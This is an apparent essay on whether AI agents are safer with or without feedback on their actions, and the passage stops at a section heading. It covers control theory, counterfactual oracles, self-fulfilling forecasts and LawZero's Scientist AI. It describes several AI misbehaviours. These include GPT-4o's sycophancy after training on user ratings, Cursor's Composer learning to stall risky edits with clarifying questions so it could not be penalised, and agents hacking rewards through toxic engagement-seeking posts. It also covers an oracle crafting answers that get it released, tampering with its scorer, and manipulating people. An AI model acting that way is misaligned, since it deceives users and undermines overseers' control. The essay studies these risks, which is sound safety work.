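# What AI agents lose and gain when they cannot observe the results of their actions

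## What it means to act with and without feedback

In control engineering, a system runs open loop when it follows a fixed plan regardless of the results of its actions. It runs closed loop, or with feedback, when it uses the measured results of earlier actions to choose the next one. An AI agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can work either way. AI safety researchers disagree about which is safer, because feedback lets an agent recover from its mistakes but also learn which messages influence people.

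A toaster on a timer runs open loop. It heats for the set time regardless of what is in the slot. MIT's *What is Control Theory?* points out that frozen bread may therefore not thaw fully, and that one kind of loaf may burn at a setting that suits another. A sensor for doneness or a person watching the toast would close the loop.

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, uses a thermostat to name the parts of a closed-loop system. The thermometer is the sensor. The controller compares its reading with the chosen temperature and opens or shuts the furnace's gas valve. The controller acts on the house, which engineers call the process and writers on AI call the environment. A disturbance is a change in the environment that the agent did not cause and had not planned for, such as a cold wind or an open door. The thermostat does not have to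 forecast the wind, because the controller opens the valve when the room cools. If the furnace ran on a timer instead, the wind would have its full effect on the room's temperature. Engineers measure how much of a disturbance's effect remains as the sensitivity, which is 1 without feedback.

A feedback controller brings its sensor's reading to a target, which may not give the owner what he wants. One of the textbook's authors installed new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat. When he bakes dinner on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the heating shuts off, and his study gets too cold.

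### Fixed plans and responsive ones

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the two kinds as functions. Let $o_t$ stand for what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ for its action and $r_t$ for its reward, the score it receives. An open-loop policy is

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_0),$$

the probability of each action given only the first observation. A closed-loop policy is

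$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the whole history up to the present. Their open-loop examples include HuggingGPT, in which a language model draws up a complete sequence of tasks from the user's request and does not revise it in the light of what the tools return. On the closed-loop side they put Mobile-Bench, a test in which agents operate a phone and take in the state of its screen as they go.

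*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a small example in which being able to observe the result of the first action changes which first action is best. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. Moving down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Moving up first leads, with equal probability, to one of two places. In one, a second move up earns 30 and down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that must choose both moves in advance can expect only 15 from starting up, so it starts down and earns 20. An agent that can see which place it has reached before choosing its second move starts up and earns 30 every time.

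MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* notes that an open-loop plan does as well as a closed-loop one when nothing is random, because a planner who knows the rules can work out every result ahead of time.

An agent can therefore act without feedback and still know a lot about its situation. Both agents in the example know the odds and the payoffs exactly. Power station operators know how demand for electricity rises and falls over a day, so they can raise steam before the demand arrives, using only a forecast. Similarly, an agent that never hears back from the people it writes to may have a very good model of how people in general respond. This matters for the safety argument because withholding results does not remove what the agent already knows.

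Planning can also fall between open-loop and closed-loop. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A planner that scores only fixed sequences of actions rates "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, finds both risky, and may prefer a long detour. If it makes a new fixed plan after each real observation, it will take the unblocked passage if it gets inside, but it still undervalues entering because it doesn't account for being able to choose later. Such a planner uses feedback, but less fully than one that plans for its own future choices.

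A single machine can also mix the two. In an autonomous helicopter that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cites, the software never revises the planned path during the flight, while a lower-level controller keeps observing the craft and correcting its motion. Whether a system counts as open or closed loop also depends on where one draws its boundary. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a language model on its own as open loop, because it produces text from whatever text it receives and keeps nothing between steps. The harness, the surrounding software that runs the model's commands and puts the results into its next input, closes the loop. This fits the definition in FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, which calls systems closed loop when they influence one another in a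 cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle.

### What an agent may not observe

"Withholding observations" can mean withholding at least four things. Suppose a clinic has an agent write its appointment reminders. The agent may or may not observe the state of the world, such as which slots are free today. It may or may not observe the effects of its own actions, such as whether a message went out or bounced. The third category is a subset of those effects, people's reactions, such as a patient's angry reply or the fact that a guilt-inducing reminder fills more slots than a plain one. The fourth is corrections and reward, such as the manager's instruction to stop sending messages at night or a score for each kept appointment.

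Li and colleagues' formalism uses one function for the agent's reward and another for its observations, so a designer could supply either without the other. The two are harder to separate in practice. An agent that cannot read patients' replies but can see the calendar may work out which wording succeeded by comparing bookings with the messages it sent. Corrections are harder still to separate, because a manager's instruction to stop is itself a person's reaction to what the agent did.

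### Three loops

Results can influence an agent's behavior in three ways, and most deployed systems use all of them. The execution loop brings results to the agent while it is carrying out a task. The training loop changes the agent through reward or retraining, so that it behaves differently next time. In the outer loop, people or other systems watch the agent's results and change its plan, instructions or training.

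ChatGPT shows how the loops can conflict. In the execution loop, the model reads each reply before it writes the next message. In the training loop, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes combined, and acknowledges that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In the outer loop, OpenAI caught the problem late. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. After launch, staff watched usage for two days, changed the model's standing instructions, and then restored the earlier version.

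Composer, a coding agent from the software company Cursor, reads files, runs terminal commands and receives the output as it works. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training loop that turns users' responses into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. At one point, this loop taught Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

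Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post, depend on reactions more directly than either. In *RecoMind* (2025), the input at each step includes the latest items the system showed and what the user did with each one, such as saving or hiding it. Its developers train it on simulated users, so only the execution loop can include real people. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its recommender on real users' behaviour. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version learned from a reward model, a learned substitute for users' judgement, and a recommender may learn to exploit the flaws in such a model. The newer version takes its reward from actual viewing. Kuaishou's staff close the outer loop with A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions, on apps with 400 million daily users. The new version raised time spent by 0.467%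 on the main app and 0.741% on the lighter one. Time spent is a main measure in those tests, so a system that held people's attention in ways they later regretted could pass them.

Much of the dispute over feedback arises because writers mean different loops. Gordon Worley's blog post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues for restricting closed-loop systems, by which he mostly means AI that improves itself without a person in the process, in a training loop with no outer loop around it. He also notes that a language model whose parameters never change may still adjust its behaviour through its memory, so it can look open at one level and be closed at another. Li and colleagues call training on a fixed dataset "open-loop" because the model's answers have no consequences there. A model trained this way can still read every reply in a conversation, while a model trained on heavy feedback can draw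 up a plan and never check how it went. Someone can therefore object to agents retraining themselves on users' reactions without objecting to agents reading error messages.

### Manipulation

The main danger here is manipulation, which means influencing people's beliefs, preferences or reactions by means they would not endorse, because this serves the agent's objective. Those means distinguish it from rational persuasion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. The report warns that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, classifies influence as manipulation when it bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting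 a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study counts deception as a special case of manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts people's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged.

The last clause, about the agent's objective, reflects a point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something when influencing it is a way to raise the agent's score. A recommender whose score is its total reward over many sessions has such an incentive over its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. A system with this incentive may still lack the data or the ability to act on it.

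Whether an agent that never sees a reaction can manipulate anyone depends partly on how intent is defined, and Carroll and colleagues report two accounts that differ on this point. On Henry Ashton's account, a system intends a result only if, among other conditions, it can observe when the result occurs. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask, roughly, whether the agent had alternatives and whether the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the agent's own model of the world and its own goals. Their test does not require observation, and it seems the better guide for safety purposes, because someone who posts a threatening letter and leaves town before it arrives can still mean to frighten the person who opens it.

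Researchers disagree about when withholding observations from an agent lowers the risk of manipulation and when it makes the agent unsafe. Worley and others argue that an agent with less feedback is less able to optimise against people, so developers should limit the feedback it gets. Their opponents answer that such an agent drifts, fails when the world changes and cannot respond to correction. A third group would keep most feedback and remove only the causal paths through which the agent can raise its score by changing people.

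## The case for agents that do not see what their actions do

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (March 2024), Gordon Worley argues for restricting feedback because he thinks AI that uses it to correct itself is more likely to threaten human survival. He compares two machines that make paperclips. One cannot observe how many it makes, so it keeps working as designed until a person changes it. The other observes its output and, if its circuits let it use the information, changes its own methods to make more. When a person has to make each improvement, that person can also ask whether it is a good idea. Worley draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, where a "dead hand" that launches automatically is potentially much more dangerous than a system that leaves the final decision to a human.

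He wants governments to limit closed-loop AI, probably through a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. He thinks this would make events less likely to get out of control before people could judge them, though he does not expect it to remove the risk. He guesses that the moratorium would make us "20% safer" but gives no calculation, so the figure indicates little more than that he expects a modest benefit.

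Worley also writes that an open-loop system cannot do any optimisation itself. This is true of learning from results but not of planning, because an agent with a good model of its environment can compare thousands of plans before it acts and choose the best. But it cannot find out that the model was wrong, or respond to how chance events turned out. His argument is therefore strongest for the training loop, where a system that does not observe its results stays the same until someone changes it.

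Worley extends the argument, more tentatively, to the execution loop. When a commenter asked whether language models that keep no memory between calls are largely open loop, he answered that in a sense they are. He added that minimising the feedback AI can respond to would make it marginally safer, because it would have fewer opportunities to behave unexpectedly in situations unlike its training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, offers some support for this. It describes how agents that process their own earlier outputs may come to optimise a stand-in for the real goal, for instance by writing more and more toxic posts to raise engagement on social media. An agent that never learned how much engagement its posts drew could not adjust them in response.

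### Worley's own doubts

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* lists five problems with the proposal:

- No system is truly open loop, because the physical world always carries some of a system's outputs back to its inputs. Worley thinks engineers can come close enough by making systems ignore weak and unexpected signals.
- Anyone can make a closed-loop system by connecting open-loop ones. A program that writes advertisements and a program that counts sales form a loop as soon as somebody passes the counts to the writer.
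- A system may look open at one level and be closed at another, as a language model with a memory can.
- A closed-loop AI may pass for an open-loop one until it has optimised so far that nobody can control it.
- People will go on improving open-loop AIs. Each is then part of a closed loop with a person in it, and can still become a dangerous maximiser.

Adaptation through memory is already a problem in language models. *COBALT* (2026) reports experiments in which models revised their code over several attempts using feedback from faulty test cases. Even the latest models changed their code to fit the wrong feedback in a considerable number of cases, though their parameters stayed the same. A moratorium that only stopped models from retraining themselves would not prevent this.

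The most serious problem for Worley concerns people improving open-loop AIs, because the safety he hopes for comes entirely from those people's judgement. OpenAI's staff, for example, reviewed the flattering version of GPT-4o and still launched it.

One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gets its safety mainly from "crippling its capabilities". Worley mostly agreed, but replied that most AI safety policy proposals work the same way, and that he was describing how a government might deliberately reduce capabilities, not a method for building safe AI. His answer is fair, but it means the moratorium would last only as long as governments were willing to give up what closed-loop systems can do.

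Industry already depends on closed-loop systems. Jordan Reynolds, another commenter, pointed out that manufacturers have used neural networks for closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work on similar principles. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far and how fast the controller can change each setting. Reynolds would also narrow the definition of a closed loop to systems that receive an evaluation of their output against some objective. The moratorium would then cover a chatbot that receives a score for each reply, but not one that only rereads its own earlier words. This seems a better target for Worley's purposes, since a system needs some measure of success before it can improve at anything.

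### Predictions that make themselves come true

A moratorium on self-improvement would do nothing about an agent that can already predict how people respond. Such an agent could choose a message that will influence its reader without observing the reaction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) examine this harder case in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, using the example of an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward would then give an answer that leads to its release, whatever the question. Isolating the machine does not prevent this, because the operators still let its answers out.

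An oracle can also do harm without escaping. If investors trust its forecast that share prices will rise, they buy, and prices rise. A forecast of a fall would also have come true, because they would have sold. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, when it equals what the forecaster believes will happen given that it has made that prediction.

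A question may have several fixed points, and then the oracle's answer partly decides what happens. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine an event that becomes 80% likely if the oracle announces 80%, and 30% likely if it announces 30%. Both answers are accurate, but an oracle that maximises its expected score will announce 80%, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for announcing 30%. The oracle has then chosen the more predictable future, though nobody asked it to choose. Rubi and Johannes worry about this preference because a world in which everyone had died might be very easy to predict.

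*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces social scientists' debate about public predictions to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that correct public prediction was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public prediction can exist. Their proofs do not settle which prediction to announce when several would be correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even an AI that only makes predictions would in effect be free to make that choice.

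### How the counterfactual oracle works

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke set it up as follows.

1. A person asks about some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer $o$, which nobody has read yet.
2. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs. The oracle cannot influence whether it does.
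3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only afterwards do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until the true value of $F$ is known, compares it with $o$, and gives the oracle a score $S(F, o)$.

Let $I_E$ equal 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 when it does not. The reward is then

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o).$$

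$S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of $F$. The usual example is minus the squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. With this rule the oracle's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}(R) = -P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right].$$

The oracle cannot change $P(E)$, the probability of an erasure. It also cannot change the variance or the mean of $F$ in an erased episode, because nobody reads $o$ there and so $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$. All it can do is make the last term zero, by answering

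$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E),$$

the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. If people did read the scored answers, the mean and the variance would both depend on $o$, and the oracle could raise its score by making the world more predictable.

For a similar reason, the oracle gains nothing by trying to escape. A message persuading people to release it can work only if they read it, and they read it only when no erasure has occurred. By then the oracle has already received its score of 0. In an erased episode, the same message scores badly because it is a bad forecast. This argument assumes that the automated scorer cannot be manipulated.

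This design withholds much less than Worley's language suggests. The oracle may know a great deal about people, and during training it learns how its forecasts compare with events. But its reward never depends on how people reacted to an answer. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the idea in ordinary machine learning terms. An erased episode is a training episode, and its correct answer comes from a world that the oracle did not influence. Since the erasures continue as long as people use the oracle, it can keep adjusting as the world changes. Random selection also means that training questions do not differ systematically from the rest, provided the oracle cannot predict which ones they will be.

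*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that the design also works for a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines the erasures to the model that the system plans with, so the operators never have to throw away a real answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle as a diagram in which the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

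### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody reads the forecast, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$, so profits run from 25 down to 0. When the forecast is public, investors and consumers respond to it. If a company would have made $b$ in silence and the oracle forecasts $p$, the company makes

$$0.7b + 0.6p.$$

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company as input and produced a forecast. It learned only from erased episodes, and its error in them fell to zero. For a company with $b = 6$ it therefore forecasts 6, but once people have read the forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

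An oracle that learned from published outcomes would instead keep raising its forecast. After forecasting 6 and observing 7.8, it would forecast 7.8 and observe 8.88, then forecast 8.88 and observe about 9.53. It would settle where the forecast equals the result, so $p = 0.7b + 0.6p$, which gives $p = 1.75b$, or 10.5 for this company (author's own calculation). That forecast would be exactly right, but it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters.

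The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but it is wrong about nearly every company whose forecast it publishes. Each published forecast is too low by $0.3b$. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1 (author's own calculation), so forecasts typically miss by more than 4, while published profits average 16.25.

The experiment shows the design's drawback more clearly than its protection. The network could not plan and had no escape message to send, and each company had only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the network never had a choice between futures. The published forecasts still changed profits, from 6 to 7.8 in the example, but the design removes any reward for moving them in a particular direction.

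### Answers about a world nobody lives in

When Armstrong offered $1,000 in 2019 for good questions to put to an oracle, he acknowledged in *Contest* that a counterfactual answer might mean nothing real to its readers, since it concerns "another world, that we don't inhabit". This is Heitzig's main objection. Such an answer assumes that nobody will read it, but anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption is false from the start. A founder whose investors will see the answer, for example, doesn't want to know how likely her startup would be to succeed if nobody saw the answer.

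His alternative is to report a range. Under certain conditions, including that a higher forecast never leads to a lower result, the range runs from the value expected with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. For the company with $b = 6$, it would run from 6 to 10.5 (author's own calculation). If people act on any figure in this range, the resulting profit also falls within it. A rule set in advance determines the range, so the oracle has nothing to choose. A wide range may not be very useful to the founder.

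Some questions, though, are better asked about a world in which nobody receives the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. City officials can ask how bad next month's flooding would be if nobody got a warning, then use the answer to decide whether to build barriers. They won't mind if the forecast then turns out wrong.

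The oracle also learns slowly under this design. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it learns from only about one question in a hundred, and whoever needed that answer has to do without it. Rubi and Johannes list this among the design's drawbacks.

### Questions that a machine can score

The automated scorer limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke require a question precise enough for a machine to check the answer against events, and those events must take place. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

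People can get around some of this by committing themselves in advance. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year, and compare their work. The oracle can then forecast which team would most consistently outperform the others. One entrant suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI research forum over some future period, and scoring the oracle by how closely its text resembled the posts people actually wrote. A machine-learning model would have to judge the resemblance, and the entrant noted that the oracle might produce text that attacks this model. More interesting questions require a more capable scorer, which is harder to secure.

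Another entry asked the oracle to predict the message its user would send back from a week in the future, which could include scientific papers or the locations of disasters. A commenter warned that this could be dangerous even if the oracle is perfectly honest, because a hostile AI that took power during that week could write the message, and the oracle would pass it on to the present user. If people asked for messages that quoted later messages, a hostile AI decades away could do the same. Commenters proposed a partial remedy. After a forecast is erased, people would stop using oracles for as many days as it covers, and insurance would compensate customers. This breaks long chains of messages, but a hostile AI that arises within the period covered by a single forecast could still get its message through.

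Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the system can say but not what it can observe. It must choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe are safe, such as yes and no. Its reward can depend on events that its answer influenced, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions, but it has little room to manipulate anyone. Combining several of these oracles brings back the danger, because two answers that are safe separately may form a harmful message together.

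### More than one oracle

The formula $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ describes a world without this oracle's answer, but that world may still contain another oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid people to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask, it will describe a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

Rubi and Johannes think competition would make this hard to prevent. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes account of the other's, and the only pairs of forecasts consistent with each other are fixed points. The company example shows how completely this can undo the design. Suppose that when one forecast is erased, people react to the other exactly as they would have reacted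 to a single public forecast. Then the two oracles forecast

$$p_1 = 0.7b + 0.6p_2, \qquad p_2 = 0.7b + 0.6p_1,$$

and the only solution is $p_1 = p_2 = 1.75b$ (author's own calculation). Two counterfactual oracles would thus both announce 10.5, the same self-fulfilling figure that one ordinary oracle would have reached.

A single oracle can run into the same problem if its users rephrase a question after an erasure and ask it again. A commenter on Dai's post suggested fixing this by having every oracle use the same random source to decide which answers to erase, so that all the answers to a question disappear together. This would work within one company, but rivals would have to agree to go without forecasts at the same moments, and each would gain by cheating.

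### Would training produce an indifferent oracle?

The safety argument depends on the oracle trying only to score well on the current question. If it instead tried to get a high total score across all the questions it will receive, it might give less accurate answers now to get easier questions later. Erasing some answers would not remove this incentive, because people would still read most of them, and what they read affects what they ask next.

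The commenters on Dai's post disagreed about how likely training is to produce such an oracle. One described a training method that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. Run for long enough, this method will leave a model that acts to secure its success in every future episode, even though the method scored only one episode at a time. Gradient descent, the usual method, however, makes small changes that reduce the error on the current question, so it should push a model away from sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later. Another commenter replied that training may find models that plan beyond the episode more easily, especially in the real world, where one episode blends into the next.

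Gradient descent seems to give decent protection for numerical forecasts, where there is one best answer and any departure from it lowers the score. Long written answers are less secure because many wordings may score equally well, and an oracle with a preference about the future could choose among them without losing accuracy.

Even an oracle that considers one question at a time might try to influence the result. Dai first thought a simple, well-protected scorer would prevent this. A commenter objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which a clever enough system could tamper with. Dai came to think that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent", an oracle that reduces its real error while behaving as though it could not influence the correct answer, even if it could break out and change that answer.

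Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it does not take into account how its predictions affect outcomes. They think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they do not know how to make it likelier. An oracle that learns from historical data never meets a case in which its prediction changed the outcome, so nobody can tell from that data whether it will take such effects into account later. They do offer one reason for optimism about honesty. Reporting its real estimate takes an oracle less computation than working out which report would score best, and the two give identical results throughout such training, so training may produce an oracle that simply reports its real estimate.

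### The Scientist AI

LawZero, an AI safety organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has developed the most ambitious current version of this position. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing every training signal that carries information about the consequences of a predictor's predictions, which it calls consequence invariance. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and then receives a reward that depends on what happened. The predictor instead learns from a fixed body of data in which each claim is labelled with who made it, so that it learns what people have said without treating all of it as true.

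The proposal builds on Armstrong and O'Rourke, who ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. The developers instead ask how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer $q$, and they repeat this for different values of $q$. For the company with $b = 6$, a good predictor would reply that announcing 6 leads to 7.8 and announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5. These predictions account for the effect of people reading the announcement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of which figure to announce to separate software that follows written, auditable criteria.

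Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is an open problem. We can test only the announced forecast against what happens, and we have to estimate what would have followed from announcing any of the others.

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that, at any point in training,

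$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors found in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by accuracy. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small is that nothing in training rewards those errors. These are arguments about what training will probably do, and the theorem does not establish them. The bound is also meant for harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it offers little assurance against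 one slanted forecast that misleads one reader.

Even with consequence invariance, Bengio and colleagues allow later observations of predictions' effects into the dataset for a subsequent training run, as ordinary facts about the world. A predictor trained on these observations could learn a good deal about how people respond to forecasts, but no part of its training would reward it for using that knowledge to influence people.

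## The case for keeping feedback

Researchers who defend feedback argue that a system acting for a long time will meet events nobody foresaw, and that the resulting errors can build up unless something notices and corrects them. The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Beren Millidge have each made this argument by comparing AI with a journey.

### A car and a rocket

Shah imagines programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, the programmers could work out all the car's actions before it set off if they could predict the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction along every part of the road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel. Shah doubts that anyone will ever manage this, even with powerful AI, because small errors in the predictions would compound during the drive. It is much easier to build a controller that uses sensors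 to follow the road and keep the car pointing in roughly the right direction.

Shah applies this argument to "ambitious value learning", the hope that an AI could learn a description of what people want that is complete enough to guide it in every future situation. New technologies will change people's lives and preferences in ways nobody can predict. Shah compares these changes to disturbances in control theory, with new data about what people want as the feedback. He thinks any proposal needs some way to take in this data when circumstances are radically different, though he doesn't think people must steer the AI every few moments. Even in schemes where an AI follows the judgement of simulated people, he thinks the simulated people should have experiences similar to those of real people, so that they give good feedback.

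Millidge's 2025 argument is about AI that keeps learning after its initial training and may eventually redesign itself repeatedly (recursive self-improvement). He imagines a world where people want to reach Mars but have no concept of feedback. Their engineers aim a rocket, fire it and let it coast. Turbulence and uneven thrust alter its direction slightly as it leaves the atmosphere, and it misses Mars by millions of kilometres. Physicists there conclude that nobody can aim a rocket at another planet, and some offer proofs. Millidge points out that their reasoning is correct for a rocket that nobody can steer. Real spacecraft use sensors and thrusters to correct their course, so their launch angle only has to be roughly right.

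Millidge thinks a lot of AI safety theory has the same gap. It assumes that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself, and then hope that those values survive. He agrees that this would almost certainly fail. He would have developers test the AI after each round of improvement and correct any shift in its values through further training or direct changes to its internal workings. He also notes that a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat, for example, controls a house's temperature without simulating how heat moves through the house. This gives him some hope that people could use weaker AI systems to control stronger ones.

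### Who observes the results

Both arguments are mainly about the outer loop, in which people or their tools watch an AI and correct it. Neither shows that the AI has to observe its own results. The owner of Worley's first paperclip machine can count the paperclips and adjust the machine. A developer who agrees with Millidge entirely could still build an agent that never learns whether anyone answered its emails, as long as staff read the answers and retrain the agent when necessary.

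The reasoning about errors carries over to an agent's own observations because it applies whenever a planner cannot fully predict the world. For example, an agent booking a trip needs to know when a flight has sold out. A person could check each step and tell the agent the result, but would then be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

However, human feedback about values can change the agent's target, while feedback in the execution loop only brings the result closer to the target the agent already has, even if that target is wrong.

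### How feedback shrinks an error

A simple model from control engineering shows how large the benefit can be. Let $u$ be the agent's action, $P$ the strength of the environment's response to it, $d$ a disturbance and $y$ the result:

$$y = Pu + d.$$

If an agent wants a result of 10, believes that $P = 1$ and expects no disturbance, it chooses $u = 10$. But if $P$ is actually 1.2 and $d = 0.5$, the result is $1.2 \times 10 + 0.5 = 12.5$, which is 2.5 above the target.

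An agent with feedback can instead make its action proportional to the remaining error, $u = K(r - y)$. Here $r$ is the target and $K$ is the gain, which measures how strongly the agent reacts to each unit of error. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$y = PK(r - y) + d,$$

and solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{PK}{1+PK}\,r + \frac{1}{1+PK}\,d.$$

With a gain of 50, $PK$ is 60 and the result is 600.5/61, or about 9.84. The agent now misses the target by about 0.16 (author's own calculation), although it has no more information about $P$ or $d$ than before.

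The factor that multiplies the disturbance is the sensitivity,

$$S = \frac{1}{1+PK}.$$

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give the same expression for systems that change over time, where $P$ and $K$ depend on how fast the disturbance varies. Without feedback, $K$ is zero, so $S$ is 1. In the example, $S$ is 1/61, so the disturbance of 0.5 moves the result by about 0.008. Engineers call this reduction disturbance rejection.

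The same factor reduces the effect of a wrong model. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) gives the example of an amplifier that multiplies its input by 10,000. With feedback around it, the whole system multiplies its input by 0.99990. If the amplifier's own gain then rises by 20%, the whole system's gain rises only to 0.99992 (author's own calculation). The feedback removes nearly all of the amplification. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave up amplification for stability in this way in 1927, when he used feedback to build stable amplifiers for long telephone lines out of vacuum tubes whose behaviour drifted.

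A fixed plan does better when the model is perfect. If $P$ had been 1, with no disturbance, the first agent would have hit 10 exactly, while the agent with feedback would have reached only 500/51, or about 9.80. The feedback agent acts in proportion to the error, so some error has to remain for it to keep acting. A car's cruise control avoids this by also responding to the sum of past errors. In one textbook simulation, the same cruise controller brings cars weighing 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms to the chosen speed in about five seconds.

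An AI agent can get a similar benefit by revising its last attempt. Suppose it starts with the planned action of 10 and changes its action by half of the miss after each result. Its results are 12.5, 11, 10.4 and 10.16, because each correction leaves 40% of the previous error (author's own calculation). Three corrections bring it as close to the target as a gain of 50 did, even if it never learns that $P$ is 1.2.

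These examples assume an accurate sensor and a stable feedback loop. With noise, delay or instability, feedback can make performance worse. Johansson notes in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* that feedback amplifies disturbances at frequencies where the sensitivity is above 1.

Disturbance rejection also explains why feedback worries people like Worley. Suppose the clinic's reminder agent has a target for bookings, and patients' reluctance to come in keeps the number below it. In the formula, this reluctance is a disturbance, just like a faulty mail server. An agent that observes the bookings and adjusts its wording will reduce the effect of either one. With a sensitivity of 1/61, patients' reluctance would have almost no influence on how many booked. The clinic would welcome this if the patients were just putting off a check-up. But if they had good reasons to stay away, feedback would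 make the agent very effective at overriding their judgement, perhaps by making them feel guilty.

### How errors grow over time

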